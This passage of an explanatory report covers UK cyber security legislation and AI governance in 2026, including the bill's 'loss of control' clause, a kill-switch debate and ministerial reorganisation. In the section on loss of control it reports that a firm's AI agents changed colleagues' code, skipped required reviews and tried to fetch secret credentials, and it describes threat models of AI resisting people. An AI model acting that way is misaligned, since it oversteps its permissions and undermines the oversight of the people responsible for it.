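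In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones used an amendment to ask whether the bill's definition of a digital service included AI models and agents. Lord Clement-Jones also proposed a "kill switch". According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government replied that Britain could not simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good reply to anyone who expects a switch to end the danger worldwide, but a weaker one to those who only want to keep a failing agent out of British hospitals. The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by a data company executive, has a better argument against the switch. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and tools, and they would do more good by knowing which passwords and networks each agent can reach, so that they could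 cut off one agent without shutting down everything else.

Two other proposals dealt with institutions. Lord Tarassenko, an engineering professor, tabled amendments on statutory powers for AISI, close to what Labour had promised in 2024. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience because the bill covered only 12 sectors and left out much of the economy. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reported that the government was rejecting a single regulator, as it had for AI in general. The government was also adding 64 amendments of its own, including powers over high-risk suppliers.

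### The AI clause

The government tabled its clause on AI on 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation (rules made under an Act), after consulting industry.

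Commentators read the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an article for the opinion site UnHerd, read it as granting broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. She argued that a developer could come under the bill as a "critical supplier" if, for instance, an energy company used its model. She also objected that the government had added the clause at the last stage for substantial changes, leaving peers perhaps one day to examine it.

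In *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for LBC, Jack Miller argued that the clause did too little. He is the technology chief of HelmGuard, a firm that monitors AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in stricter rules. In his account, ministers could use the clause to request information after an incident that resulted from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but organisations would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When MPs debated the amended bill in late November, Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

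Both readings could be right about different stages. A power to gather information after an incident looks modest at first, but ministers can do much more with it if later rules cover developers and let officials demand tests. Until those rules exist, Polo's objection largely holds. The clause gives the government a new power, which she had said was missing, but no developer is yet required to test a model, report a dangerous failure or delay a release. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce risks continuously and report serious incidents promptly.

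Smith also worried that rules would slow British access to new models, which the country needs for its own defence. She cited research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The gap between Britain and the EU is fairly small given how different their AI laws are. The clause cannot explain the British delays, since it did not exist at the time.

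### What "loss of control" means in the bill

In 2023 DSIT used "loss of control" to describe two large dangers: people gradually handing decisions over to AI, and AI systems resisting people. The phrase has a narrower meaning in the bill, and the prime minister used the idea of control in another sense in November.

| Text | What people would lose control of | How it would happen |
|---|---|---|
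| DSIT's paper, October 2023 | Decisions across the economy | Organisations gradually hand them to AI |
| DSIT's paper, October 2023 | Advanced AI systems | The systems seek influence and work against people |
| The bill's AI clause, October 2026 | An AI agent involved in a security incident | The agent acts without effective oversight |
| Burnham's warning, November 2026 | The development of AI itself | AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement |

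The bill covers single events that have already happened. An agent with badly set permissions that deletes a hospital's records could presumably count, even if it had no aim of its own and was switched off within minutes. DSIT would probably have treated such a case as an accident or a security failure. The smaller meaning is practical because a regulator can investigate an event but not a catastrophe that has not occurred. It also suits the incidents of 2026, in which agents temporarily exceeded their authority without gaining lasting power.

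But ministers could now say they had legislated on loss of control, even though they had not addressed the danger the phrase referred to in 2023. The agents that most worried DSIT might cause no incident until it was too late to respond. At best, reports on smaller failures would give early warning, and near misses are the most important of these. HelmGuard's own agents had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and in one case tried to fetch secret credentials from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so it caused no incident.

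The clause applies only after an incident, so it also does not cover DSIT's slower route. Miller objected to the clause, saying that "you can't lose oversight you never had" and that most businesses do not know what their agents are doing. He did not mention the 2023 paper, but he was describing much the same problem, in which organisations give work to AI because it is convenient and then cannot supervise it.

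### Ministers and departments after July 2026

Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished DSIT, which had introduced the cyber bill. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes how the new government divided the work.

| Subject | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| AI strategy and AISI | Kanishka Narayan, minister of state for AI, in the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
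| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Narayan leads it and Lord Vallance chairs it |
| Cyber security policy and the cyber bill | DCMS, with its cyber minister |
| Defence against cyberattacks across government, and the National Cyber Action Plan | Dan Jarvis, the security minister |
| Online safety and digital public services | DCMS |
| Research and its commercial use | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
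| AI Cabinet Committee, announced in November | Andy Burnham |

Narayan attends Cabinet but is not a full member, and he has no department or budget. Dods Political Intelligence called the result "centralisation without consolidation", because AI strategy had moved closer to the prime minister while the means to carry it out were spread across several departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned of lost focus and expertise. The Financial Times reported that some technology leaders welcomed AI's move closer to the centre of government.

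The cyber bill illustrates the difficulty. Narayan announced the changes on loss of control, but the cyber minister's department is taking the bill through Parliament. The security minister runs the wider programme, and the institute that understands the agents sits in the Cabinet Office. The handover itself seems to have been quick, as DCMS was already issuing the government's cyber security newsletter by September (DCMS, 2026).

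The reorganisation also separated two of DSIT's old headings from the third more firmly than any earlier change had. AISI, which works on misuse and loss of control, moved to the centre of government. Online safety, the policy area most directly concerned with the information environment, moved from Narayan's job to DCMS. One ordinary reason was that DCMS already dealt with broadcasting and the press. The technology secretary had answered for all three headings, but now no minister below the prime minister does.

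### The position in December 2026

At the beginning of December the cyber bill was close to becoming law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* said the government would pass it with one more amendment, a commitment to review whether the new rules should also cover the government's own services. The government was responding to an attack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline in November. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools, but investigators had not yet identified the attackers.

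He also said that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* pointed out that he gave no breakdown. Reports may rise because there are more attacks or because victims have learned to look for AI, so the figure is a reason for concern but does not measure how much attacks have increased.

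The National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, published on 3 December, announced the plan's main measure. The government would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms to criminals who lock or steal their data, and would require medium and large companies to report such attacks. It intended to legislate for this in a separate National Security Bill. It also announced £90 million to help smaller businesses and described £60 million from the Budget for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence.

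All of this falls under misuse. In the measures the Cabinet Office announced, AI is mostly a tool for defenders, and none of the measures binds the companies that develop frontier models. In a Downing Street release the same week, Burnham asked those companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He announced no frontier AI bill, and the testing agreements were still voluntary two years after Kyle had promised to make them legally binding.

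Burnham put more weight on an international agreement. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and he wanted the group's leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposed four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

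The first guardrail is about loss of control and the fourth is partly about misuse, while the other two are ways of checking on both. In his statement, Burnham mentioned jobs only as something AI can create and did not mention bias. In that respect he stayed close to the priorities of the Bletchley Park summit. He was much more definite about the danger than DSIT had been in 2023, because AISI's directors had just warned him that AI capable of improving itself had come closer. But like the ministers in Seoul, he named no threshold at which a company would have to stop.

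AISI was to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries, as Kendall had on a smaller scale in April. This time the group includes the governments whose companies build the strongest models, which makes an agreement more valuable and harder to reach. President Trump had written in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press noted. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times.
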